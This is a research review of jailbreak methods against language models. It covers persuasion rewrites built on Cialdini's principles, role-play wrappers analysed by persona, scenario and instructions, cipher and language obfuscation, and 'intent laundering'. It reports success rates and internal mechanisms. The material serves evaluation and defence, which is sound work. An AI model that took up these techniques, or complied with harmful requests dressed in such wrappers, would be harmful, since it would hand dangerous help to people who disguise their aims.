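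Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam tested psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (what other people do) and unity (a shared identity). They had an uncensored model rewrite each of 520 harmful requests once per principle, then sent the rewrites to six open models. Here too, a request counted as a success if any of its seven rewrites worked, whereas the plain version had one try.

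The last column below estimates how far extra tries alone could have raised the plain rate p. It uses 1 − (1 − p)⁷, the maximum for seven independent tries, which assumes every request is equally likely to succeed.

| Model | Plain request, one try | Any of seven persuasive rewrites | Ceiling for seven plain tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
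| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5.3% |

For Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, the rewrites did better than repetition could explain. For the other three models, the comparison can't rule out that extra tries produced the whole gain. The paper describes the gains as roughly 56% to 97%, but these figures express each increase as a share of the persuasive rate. The increases were between 26 and 52 percentage points.

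The study ranked the principles by how informative the harmful answers were on average for each one, which avoids the problem that some principles were tried more often than others. Scarcity came first for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority for Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity for DeepSeek-R1. Reciprocity came last for every model except Llama 3, for which authority was last. One model wrote all the prompts, so a principle may also have ranked low because that model expressed it badly.

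*IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of open models in several Indian languages, found authority endorsement, misrepresentation and logical appeal much more effective than techniques such as confirmation bias. Success rates were lower in some languages, often because the models were less fluent in them rather than safer.

### Experiments with matched controls

A persuasive rewrite is usually longer than the plain request, and it may be politer, vaguer or more technical. Comparing a model's responses to the two therefore mixes the effect of persuasion with the effects of these other changes. To avoid this, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for example, both prompts said that someone had said the model would help, but only the persuasive one named a famous AI developer.

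In one study, researchers asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Each request had a persuasive version, which used one of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, and a control version. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and version, or 28,000 in total. On average, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

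The controls mattered as much as the persuasion. For the same drug request, compliance was 0.7% with the commitment control and 99.9% with the liking control, although neither was meant to persuade. Some controls were not neutral. The social proof control included the claim that only 8% of models had complied, which could discourage compliance, and the authority control named someone who knew nothing about AI. These pairs compare a strong cue with a weak or opposite one, so they can overstate the effect of adding the cue to a neutral prompt.

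In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion had a smaller effect, raising compliance from 23% to 33%. That result excludes 22 of the 49 test cases, in which either the control already drew full compliance or neither version drew any. Persuasion did not raise compliance in those cases, so the average gain across all 49 was at most about 6 points.

In May 2026, the same group published a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, in 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with persuasion. It rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant for 19.

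| Principle | Cue in the persuasive version | Control | Persuasive | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has put more effort into a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Little time remains | 54% | 63% | 9 |
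| Social proof | Other people commonly ask the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A relative asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Commitment has the largest gain and the weakest control. Its persuasive version includes an earlier exchange in which the model gave similar information, while the control is only the request. The gain could come from consistency with an earlier commitment, from the longer conversation, or from having an example of a compliant answer to follow. Without commitment, the average gain falls from 16 points to about 12.

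That control is the bare request, so it also gives a baseline for the other principles. Models complied with it 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive versions for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. The matched controls show that a famous scientist gets more help than a stranger in the same scene, but not that adding the scene helps the attacker.

The published examples for authority, liking, social proof and unity also tell the model that it is a chemistry student. Both versions include this persona, so the persona alone cannot explain the gain. The persuasion cue might still work differently without it, but the study did not test for this interaction between persuasion pressure and role-play framing.

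Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The 16-point gain therefore applies to borderline requests and may be much smaller for requests that models refuse consistently. Developers have also released much stronger models since then. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a general ranking of the principles, because each principle's effect depended heavily on how they had worded it.

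Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, reduced this dependence on wording by phrasing each pressure in three ways. They gave 20 models multiple-choice clinical decisions with either a neutral prompt or one of six pressures: authority, transfer of responsibility, urgency, threat, conformity and depersonalisation. The models chose a harmful option 14.3% of the time under the neutral prompt and 16.0% under authority, the most effective pressure. Threats had less effect than authority or being told that somebody else was responsible. Adding a short reminder to verify or escalate unsafe choices lowered the rate under authority to 9.6%, a much larger change than any of the pressures had caused.

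Choosing an unsafe option from a list is different from writing harmful instructions, so these rates cannot replace a jailbreak test. They do suggest that pressure may add little when the rest of the task stays the same.

### Separating pressure from rewording

The studies differ in which alternative explanations they exclude.

| Study | Comparison | Similar length and context | Equal number of tries |
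|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, repeated attack | Persuasive rewrites only | No | No |
| Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam | Plain request and seven rewrites | No | No |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Paired prompts | Yes, except for commitment | Yes |
| Omar and colleagues | Same case with and without pressure | Same case; length not reported | Yes |

The Sapienza conversations have no matched controls either. Students succeeded in 14.4% of conversations that used persuasion and 6.4% of those that used no technique. But the students chose their own methods and often combined them, so the difference may come from the task or from another technique.

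A tester can separate pressure from rewording by sending each request in three versions: the plain request, the reworded request with the pushing sentences deleted, and the full persuasive prompt. If their success rates are p₀, p₁ and p₂, the total gain divides into two parts:

p₂ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁)

The first part is the effect of rewording, and the second is the effect of the pushing sentences. If the rates were 5%, 20% and 25%, rewording would account for 15 of the 20 points. The second part also includes the effect of a longer prompt, so a fourth version should replace the pushing sentences with neutral ones of similar length. Each version needs the same number of tries and several wordings, because the 2025 controls show that one incidental sentence can change the result more than the persuasion does.

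## Recognising role-play and testing its parts

A role-play wrapper makes the request part of a scene, so it need not give the model a reason to comply. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) divides such wrappers into three parts. The *persona* specifies who answers and in what role, the *scenario* introduces the request as part of a situation, and the *instructions* set the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

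Instructions can fill as much of a role-play prompt as the character description does, but they are easy to overlook because they contain nothing fictional. In *JailbreakLens*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted the sentences of the templates Liu and colleagues collected into eight types. In the templates classed as character role play, 208 of 530 sentences described the character and 81 set the scene. Another 207 gave tasks, output rules, sample answers or reminders, and the remaining 34 marked where the request goes.

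### A coding test for each part

A labeller can take one sentence at a time and ask what it describes.

| Part | The sentence describes | Typical contents | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | The character the model is to play | Name, occupation, temperament, attitude to rules | A claim about who the user is |
| Scenario | The situation in which the request comes up | Place, events, other characters, a document in preparation | Persona, if the imagined world has no moral rules |
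| Instructions | The answer the model is to give | Task, format, forbidden phrases, sample answers | Persona, if the sentence tells the model to stay in character |

A user's claim to be a nurse is a pretext and belongs under persuasion pressure or intent concealment. It is not role-play, because it doesn't give the model a persona. Instructions without a persona or scenario are not role-play either, and they need their own label.

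Persona and scenario are the hardest parts to tell apart. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 classify 841 sentences, it matched the human labels 80.26% of the time. It put 23% of the scene sentences under character description, but almost never made the opposite mistake. Most of the misplaced sentences described a setting that implied something about the character, such as a world without moral limits. A written rule can settle these cases by requiring the label for what the sentence literally describes, or both labels if it describes both.

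Personas also differ in what they permit. Giarrusso and colleagues cite an earlier scheme that separates defined personas from imaginary AI systems, such as a superior model, the real model's opposite or an alternate mode of it. Giving the model a job title and asking it to play an AI with no restrictions both use personas, but only the second is an instruction to disregard its rules. Labellers should record that difference in a separate field.

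### Telling a jailbreak from fiction

Novelists, game players and students also ask for personas and dark scenes, so role-play alone is weak evidence that a request is harmful. A labeller should set the persona and scenario aside, list what a satisfactory answer would need to contain, and ask whether that content would help someone do harm outside the story.

| Request within a story | What the answer must contain | Label |
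|---|---|---|
| A poisoner boasts to a rival | Character, mood and menace | Fiction |
| A poisoner explains the method in enough detail to repeat it | Working instructions | Harmful request with role-play framing |
| A scene that the policy prohibits in any form | The prohibited depiction | Harmful request with role-play framing |

OpenAI (2025) draws a similar line in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The Model Spec bars detailed, actionable steps for harmful activities whatever the context. For example, a model may describe an illegal drug in general terms but may not give the quantities, temperatures and durations of a recipe. The document does allow gore in artistic contexts, so a story can make a violent description acceptable even though it can't do the same for a working recipe.

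The last row of the table covers cases where the depiction is itself the harm. OpenAI's rules prohibit sexual content involving minors even in stories, although such stories contain no instructions a reader could use. Labellers therefore need the policy's list of prohibited depictions as well as the test.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) treats refusing clearly hypothetical scenarios or fiction as a fault. Companies that build products on Claude may give it a persona but may not use the persona to make it abandon its principles. False statements made in a role don't break the document's honesty rules, because the model is openly performing, but this doesn't settle whether the content could do harm.

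Labelling too strictly, such as by marking every villain in a training set as a jailbreak, could make models even worse at playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that leading models portrayed villains less faithfully than good characters, and did worst at portraying deceit, manipulation and selfishness. It attributes this to a conflict with safety training.

### Plain and wrapped requests in four models

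Chowdhury and colleagues took harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a benign counterpart for each. The counterpart kept the topic, grammatical form and type of output but removed the harmful goal. For example, a request for a tutorial on committing an offence might become one for a tutorial on a lawful activity in the same field.

They then placed both versions in four wrappers of their own, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research. Unlike fantasy worlds, these professional settings also suggest a legitimate purpose, so the wrappers combine role-play framing with intent concealment under the labels used here.

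The first comparison used 520 AdvBench requests and 400 HarmBench requests. The table shows how often each model refused the harmful ones, with the wrapped rate averaged over the four wrappers.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, wrapped | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
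| Qwen3 14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, but role-play may not account for the whole drop. For three of the four models, the plain prompts included a *system message*, a general instruction that comes before the user's text, and the wrapped prompts did not. The comparison for these models therefore mixes the effect of the wrapper with the effect of removing that message. The fourth model, Gemma, had no system message in either condition.

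The plain rates also depend on how the researchers detected refusals. Gemma refused 52.7% of the plain AdvBench requests here but 98.8% in the later eight-way experiment, which used about half of the requests. The first experiment used a keyword screen, which can count a long reply as an answer if it contains both a refusal and procedural language. The later one used a language model to judge what each reply said. This change of method probably explains most of the gap.

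### All eight combinations

The eight-way experiment included or left out each of the three parts, giving 2³ = 8 versions of every prompt. The wording and order of the remaining parts and the treatment of the system message stayed the same. Chowdhury and colleagues used 257 AdvBench pairs and 200 HarmBench pairs. A language model sorted the answers into refusal, harmful compliance and "other", which covered safe discussion, irrelevant text and fragments with too little content to help anyone.

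Three of the models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, have complete results for all eight versions. The last column shows the harmful compliance expected if each part added as many points in combination as it did alone.

| Parts present | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Expected from simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | – |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% | – |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | – |
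| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% | – |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 23.1% |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% | 30.2% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | 31.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 35.6% |

No single part did much. Any two together brought harmful compliance above 50%, far more than their separate effects would predict.

The parts therefore interact. To measure the interaction between the scenario and the instructions, subtract the scenario's effect on a plain request from its effect on a request that already has instructions. With H for the rate of harmful compliance, the calculation is:

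[H(scenario and instructions) − H(instructions)] − [H(scenario) − H(none)]

For the three models, the scenario added 5.4 percentage points alone (from 13.9% to 19.3%) and 39.4 points when the instructions were present (from 26.4% to 65.8%). The difference between these effects is 34.0 points. It would be close to zero if the two parts worked independently.

Chowdhury and colleagues later added Qwen3. Across all four models, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4. In the first three models, adding the instructions had raised compliance by 46.5 points, so the increase in Qwen3 must have been much larger, at about 75 points.

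With a persona present, the interaction between scenario and instructions became slightly negative (−9.2 points), meaning that each added less when the other was there. One likely reason is that a persona combined with either part had already raised compliance a long way, leaving less room for a further increase.

### How far doubtful labels could change the estimates

The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain, including 8,001 it had labelled as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore calculated how far each estimate could move if any number of the uncertain and "other" labels were wrong.

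| Change in harmful compliance, four models | Estimate in points | 95% sampling interval | Range allowing for doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario added to instructions | +38.4 | +36.8 to +40.1 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
| Instructions added to scenario | +53.7 | +51.9 to +55.4 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Persona added to both | +12.4 | +10.8 to +14.0 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| Interaction of scenario and instructions, no persona | +35.0 | +32.9 to +37.0 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
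| Same interaction, with persona | −9.2 | −11.4 to −6.9 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

The sampling intervals are narrow because there were so many answers, but they don't account for wrong labels. The last column gives the worst case, in which every labelling error moves the estimate in the same direction. Real errors would rarely do that, so the true values are probably much closer to the estimates than these limits are.

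Even in the worst case, the scenario and the instructions each raise harmful compliance when added to the other. From the labels alone, the persona's extra contribution and the interaction could each be zero or have the opposite sign. Human labellers have not checked a representative sample of these answers.

### What a single role-play label hides

An annotator with one label for role-play would give it to every version that contains a persona or a scenario. Across those versions, harmful compliance ranged from 17.7% with a persona alone to 80.2% with the complete wrapper. If 80% of the prompts in a test set used a persona alone and 20% used the complete wrapper, the set's "role-play success rate" would be 30.2%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 67.7% for the same models and requests.

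The role-play label can also draw attention to the wrong part of a prompt. Instructions alone raised harmful compliance by 12.5 points, more than a persona (3.7) or a scenario (5.4), but a prompt with only instructions would not count as role-play. A developer who trained a model to be wary of characters and stories could therefore leave it just as vulnerable to the instructions.

A persona's effect also depends heavily on what else the request contains. In the three models, adding a persona added 3.7 points to a plain request, 24.5 to one with instructions, 31.2 to one with a scenario and 14.4 to one with both. Someone who tested personas only on plain requests would conclude that they hardly matter.

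Feng and colleagues describe a case in which the persona mattered most. A security researcher used the team's software to delete or replace parts of a successful role-play prompt and test the results on GPT-3.5. Changing the character description weakened the attack much more than changing any other part, and the researcher found the same in some other prompts. In the later experiment, removing the persona from the complete wrapper caused a drop of 14.4 points, about half the drop from removing the scenario (29.3) or the instructions (29.7).

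The older prompts mostly described a character free of ethical constraints, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues assigned professional roles. The older persona sentences may therefore have produced some of the effect that came from the instructions in the newer prompts. The case study also covered only a few prompts and one early model, so it can't show which part usually matters most.

The models refused 23.6% of requests with a persona and scenario and 23.7% of those with a scenario and instructions. But harmful compliance was 50.5% for the first pair and 65.8% for the second, because more of the answers to the first were neither refusals nor useful help. Testers should report both refusal and harmful compliance, since refusal rates alone would not show this difference.

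### From the request to the start of the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues also examined what changed inside the models. A language model splits text into short units called tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers compared these numbers in four steps:

1. They selected harmful requests that a model had refused in plain form and separated those it still refused inside the wrapper from those it no longer refused.
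2. They averaged the numbers over the tokens of the harmful requests, did the same for the benign counterparts, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, or *contrast*, shows how the model's processing of the two kinds of request differs.
3. They repeated the calculation at the tokens that mark the start of the model's answer, the last ones it reads before writing.
4. They measured how much of the plain contrast remained in the wrapped prompts.

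If r is the contrast for plain prompts and δ the contrast for wrapped ones, the score in the last step is essentially ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖². A score of 1 means the contrast along r is as strong for wrapped prompts as for plain ones, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. The table gives the range of scores across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, with each model's score averaged over the last quarter of its layers.

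| Requests | Score at the request | Score at the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, no longer refused | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| AdvBench, still refused | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| HarmBench, no longer refused | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| HarmBench, still refused | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.35 to 0.40 |

While processing the request, the models distinguished harmful from benign about equally well whether or not they went on to refuse, so the wrapper had not made the harmful request look benign to them. By the start of the answer, the distinction had weakened everywhere, and it had weakened most where refusal disappeared. Chowdhury and colleagues call this weakening *safety-relay attenuation*.

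Part of this pattern arises because the models process text from left to right. Instructions placed after a request cannot change the numbers at the request itself, only those that come later, including at the start of the answer. The gap between requests that the models still refused and those they no longer refused is therefore more informative than the gap between the two positions. The gap between the two groups of requests remained when the researchers used a common reference for both and when they excluded wrappers with few refusals. It also appeared in Gemma, where the system message did not differ.

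The researchers tested whether the start of the answer affects refusal by changing the model's internal numbers there while keeping the prompt the same. Adding back the missing part of the contrast raised refusal to 100% in the best settings, and removing the contrast from plain prompts stopped models from refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. These trials show that this position can control refusal, but they probably overstate how well the method would work on new requests, because the researchers designed and tested the change on the same requests.

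The test of a related change came closer to using separate requests, although most of them had already been used earlier in the research. In prompts with a scenario and instructions but no persona, the change moved the numbers at the start of the answer towards their average when the scenario was absent.

| Model | Change in harmful compliance, in points | Change in refusal of benign requests, in points |
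|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3 | −13.2 | +0.3 |

The more the change reduced compliance with harmful requests, the more benign requests the model refused. In Gemma, it made the model refuse most requests, harmful or not, so it would be a poor defence.

A narrower change in Llama looked more selective. Replacing the output of three *attention heads*, small components that combine information from different tokens, cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points and barely changed refusal of benign requests. But before the change, only 14.3% of answers to benign requests were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Because so few answers were useful to begin with, the test can't show that the change would preserve a model's usefulness.

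### Larger models and other wrappers

The four main models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and are far weaker than current leading systems. Chowdhury and colleagues also tried one wrapper on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, but the model still refused 64.8% of the wrapped requests. The 8-billion-parameter version refused only 8.5% in the same wrapper. Different methods of labelling the answers may account for some of that gap, but not every model loses nearly all refusal as the smaller ones did.

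Letting Qwen3 reason before answering did not help much. It still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of the wrapped AdvBench requests and 87.9% of those from HarmBench.

The researchers wrote all four main wrappers themselves, in English. They also tried program-generated role-play prompts, three for each of 50 requests. At least one succeeded for 46% to 62% of the requests, depending on the model, and the same weakening appeared at the start of the answer. This suggests that the internal pattern isn't specific to the four wrappers, but the program's prompts did not go through the eight-way comparison.

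That comparison also kept each part in a fixed position, with the persona always before the request and the instructions always after it. Some of the instructions' effect may therefore come from being last in the prompt. A tester who repeats the experiment should vary the order and write several versions of each part. Testing all eight combinations on 100 requests takes 800 prompts for each set of wordings. If that is too many, 400 are enough to measure the interaction between scenario and instructions, by testing each request alone, with the scenario, with the instructions, and with both.

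## Recognising obfuscated wording and concealed intent

Obfuscation and intent concealment need separate labels because they call for different defences, even though people use the word "disguise" for both. A filter that decodes text can expose an encoded request, but a polite, well-spelled question with a false reason attached contains nothing to decode.

### A coding test for each

To test for obfuscation, a labeller restores the prompt to ordinary spelling, order and language, without guessing why the user wrote it that way. If this reveals a harmful request that was harder to recognise before, the prompt contains obfuscation.

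To test for concealed intent, the labeller reads the restored text and writes down the purpose it states or clearly implies. The prompt contains intent concealment if the text omits or misstates the user's harmful aim and the labeller knows of that aim from another source, such as an earlier message or the plain request a tester started from.

| | Harmful purpose visible once the text is readable | Harmful purpose missing or misstated |
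|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | [request] | [request, reworded around a harmless purpose] |
| **Altered text** | [request, in code] | [request, reworded around a harmless purpose, then put in code] |

The obfuscation test has to come first. Damianakis and Psounis also tell labellers to decode hidden text before applying any other test, because they can't otherwise see a plea or a persona inside it.

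Rewording is the hardest case to classify. Damianakis and Psounis count it as obfuscation because the instruction keeps its meaning but is no longer stated plainly. In a jailbreak set, that rule would put slang in the same category as a description that hides what the user wants. A labeller can separate the two by asking whether a glossary would restore the original term. If it would, as with a street name for a drug, the change is obfuscation. If the new wording fits a lawful activity equally well, a glossary cannot reveal the purpose, and the change is intent concealment.

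Two of their other rules apply here unchanged. Writing a request in another language is obfuscation, but asking the model to translate a passage is an ordinary instruction. Invisible characters inserted into the model's input also count as obfuscation, but text hidden only from human readers, such as a comment in a web page's code, does not.

An obfuscation label describes the text, not the user's motive. Someone may write in Tamil because they speak it, and people often misspell words by accident.

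### Kinds of obfuscation

| Kind | What changes | How a labeller restores the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Letters are missing, spaced out or replaced by look-alikes | Correct the spelling |
| Encoding | Each character follows a substitution rule or a computer code | Reverse the rule |
| Low-resource language | The request is in a language with little training data | Translate it |
| Splitting | The request arrives in pieces that look harmless separately | Join the pieces |
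| Noise | Irrelevant or meaningless text surrounds the request | Delete the extra text |

Obfuscation techniques all exploit a gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covered. Test sets often contain few examples of them. In the 4,663 benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, only 252 (5.4%) used obfuscation, and all but four of those also used another class of technique. Readers can therefore learn very little about obfuscation from an average success rate over such a set.

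### Why the model has to decode the text

An obfuscated request succeeds only if the model recovers its meaning, does not refuse, and gives a usable answer. The success rate is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(decodes) × P(does not refuse, if it decodes) × P(usable answer, if it does not refuse)

If a weak model decodes 5% of coded requests and gives usable answers to 90% of those, its attack success rate is 4.5%. A stronger model that decodes 95% and refuses half of those has a rate of 47.5%, even though it refuses a much larger share of the requests it decodes.

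The same pattern appears in older results. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains ten unsafe requests for each of 44 topics, plus 20 variations of each request, including different writing styles, persuasion techniques, encodings and languages. The table shows how often five models complied with some of the versions, calculated from the published differences. A Caesar cipher shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, and an Atbash cipher reverses the alphabet.

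| Model | Plain | Misspelled | Caesar cipher | Atbash cipher | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 35% | 46% | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 16% | 2% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 30% | 1% | 0% | 60% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 69% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Most models answered requests written in cipher with nonsense, so their compliance fell almost to zero. GPT-4o complied more often with requests in the Caesar cipher than with those in plain text, probably because it could decode that cipher and its safety training had not covered it.

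In Malayalam, Mistral handled the language poorly and complied less than in English. Gemma handled it well enough to help but refused far less often than in English. GPT-4o behaved about the same in both languages, which suggests that its refusals also work in Malayalam.

Rewriting the requests in technical terms kept them readable but still raised compliance by 8 to 19 points in all eight models tested, more than misspelling did in any of them.

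Xie and colleagues counted nonsensical answers, and answers that only repeated the request, as refusals. They were right not to count these as successes, since they give the attacker nothing, but calling them refusals hides that the model made no safety decision. Testers should record "not understood" as a third outcome.

Evaluators should also pass harmless requests through the same transformation. If a model can follow only 10% of them, its low success rate on harmful requests mostly reflects poor decoding. The judge needs the same check, because some attacks ask for an encoded answer, and a judge that can't read it may mark a harmful answer as safe.

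Small models still seem to have this accidental protection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, in which two standard encodings succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. Removing the vowels, which leaves text much closer to ordinary English, succeeded 3.5% of the time on average and 9.0% on Llama 3 8B. The same protection may partly explain obfuscation's low success rate in the Sapienza conversations.

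Leading models have less of this protection. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could communicate in a new cipher without extra training, and that their refusals weakened or disappeared when they did. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) included encoded prompts among its attacks. If its title finding holds for those prompts, developers also can't count on the jailbreak to make the answers useless. If an older model passed a test set only because it couldn't read the prompts, developers have to rerun the test set on each new model.

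### Guard models trained on altered text

A guard model trained only on ordinary text can miss a harmful request that has been altered, or treat any strange-looking text as harmful. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tried to prevent both errors by training a small Russian and English guard on obfuscated examples of harmful and harmless text. They used eight transformations, including random capitals, inserted symbols and typing with the wrong keyboard layout.

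They compared it with other guards on Russian requests before and after obfuscation. "Flagged" is the share of harmless requests that a guard marked harmful, and "missed" is the share of harmful requests that it marked safe.

| Guard | Ordinary text, flagged | Ordinary text, missed | Obfuscated, flagged | Obfuscated, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6B | 2% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
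| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 0.6B | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 7% | 38% | 24% | 16% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest obfuscated harmful requests of these four models, but the much larger Qwen guard missed only slightly more and wrongly flagged far fewer harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 caught more harmful requests after obfuscation than before, but it also flagged many more harmless ones, so it may have been reacting to the strange appearance of the text.

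The "flagged" columns exaggerate the effect of obfuscation because the ordinary set contained many extra harmless requests. When Oblakov and colleagues compared the same examples before and after altering them, their guard's false alarms rose from 5.3% to 13.9% and its misses from 4.1% to 12.3%. These figures may still understate the guard's errors, because the team wrote the test set and used it during development.

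Among the alterations, text typed with the wrong keyboard layout produced the most false alarms, at 26.2%. Informal rewriting, which the guard had not seen in training, produced the most misses, at 30.7%. Over six rounds of new training data and one change of training objective, reducing one type of error on obfuscated text repeatedly increased the other. All these trials used the same model size, so a larger guard might not face the same trade-off.

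An alternative is to clean the text before classifying it. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier with a cleaning step that reverses look-alike letters, extra spaces and digits used as letters. Cleaning reduced the share of labels changed by digit substitution from 7.1% to 2.4%. But the developers had applied the alterations themselves, so the result doesn't show how the step would handle unfamiliar ones. Cleaning can't help with concealed intent, because the text is already in ordinary form.

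### Removing the alarming words

Most public test sets contain openly harmful requests. Golchin and Wetter (2026), of the data-labelling company Labelbox, argue in *Intent Laundering* that this makes models look safer than they are. They found that words and phrases with obvious criminal or harmful meanings were unusually common in AdvBench and HarmBench. Someone with a real harmful aim would have good reason to avoid such wording.

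They then had a language model rewrite the requests without the alarming language while keeping the original purpose and details. The model also moved the requests out of the real world, for example into a game. They sent both versions to ten models and repeated the test on StrongREJECT, a third public set that they had not used to develop the method.

| Test set | Requests | Mean attack success, original | Mean attack success, rewritten once |
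|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

A single rewrite greatly increased attack success for every model. On AdvBench, success rose from 1.93% to 82.61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.42% to 79.71% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Further rewriting of the failed requests raised success to between 90% and 100%, but the attacker then had several tries at each request, so the single-rewrite figures are the fairer comparison with the originals.

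AdvBench's second problem is that many of its 520 requests are near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter measured how similar the requests were on a scale where 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests had a near-duplicate in the set, and at 0.99 more than 11% did. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. Shared opening phrases can raise these scores, but the set clearly contains far fewer than 520 independent tests, so the table above uses only 207 of the requests.

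Duplicates give repeated requests extra weight in an average. A random split can also put one copy in the training set and another in the test set, so a model could score well by recognising a request almost identical to one it was trained on.

### Wording, setting or stated purpose

Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming language drives most refusals. Their experiment shows that rewriting can remove those refusals, but it doesn't show which part of the rewriting removes them.

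The new setting could have had a large effect on its own. When Chowdhury and colleagues put unaltered harmful requests inside complete role-play wrappers, harmful compliance in three small models rose from 13.9% to 80.2%. Golchin and Wetter tested different models and settings, so the two increases aren't directly comparable. Still, a change of setting can evidently cause a jump this large even when the alarming words remain.

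To separate the effects, a tester needs four versions of each request:

| | Original setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | p₀₀ | p₀₁ |
| **Neutral wording** | p₁₀ | p₁₁ |

Here p is the attack success rate. Subtracting these rates gives the separate effects of wording and setting and their interaction, as it did for the scenario and instructions in a role-play wrapper. Golchin and Wetter measured only p₀₀ and p₁₁, so the 83.68-point difference on AdvBench could come almost entirely from either the wording or the setting, or from their combination.

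Moving a request to another setting can also make the answer less harmful, because a plan for an imaginary city may leave out what someone would need in a real one. Golchin and Wetter allowed for this by counting an attack as successful only if a judge rated the answer both unsafe and practical. The judge rated about 98% to 100% of the unsafe answers practical, but an answer could count as practical even if it needed reasonable adjustments before real-world use. Nobody measured how much skill or extra information those adjustments would take.

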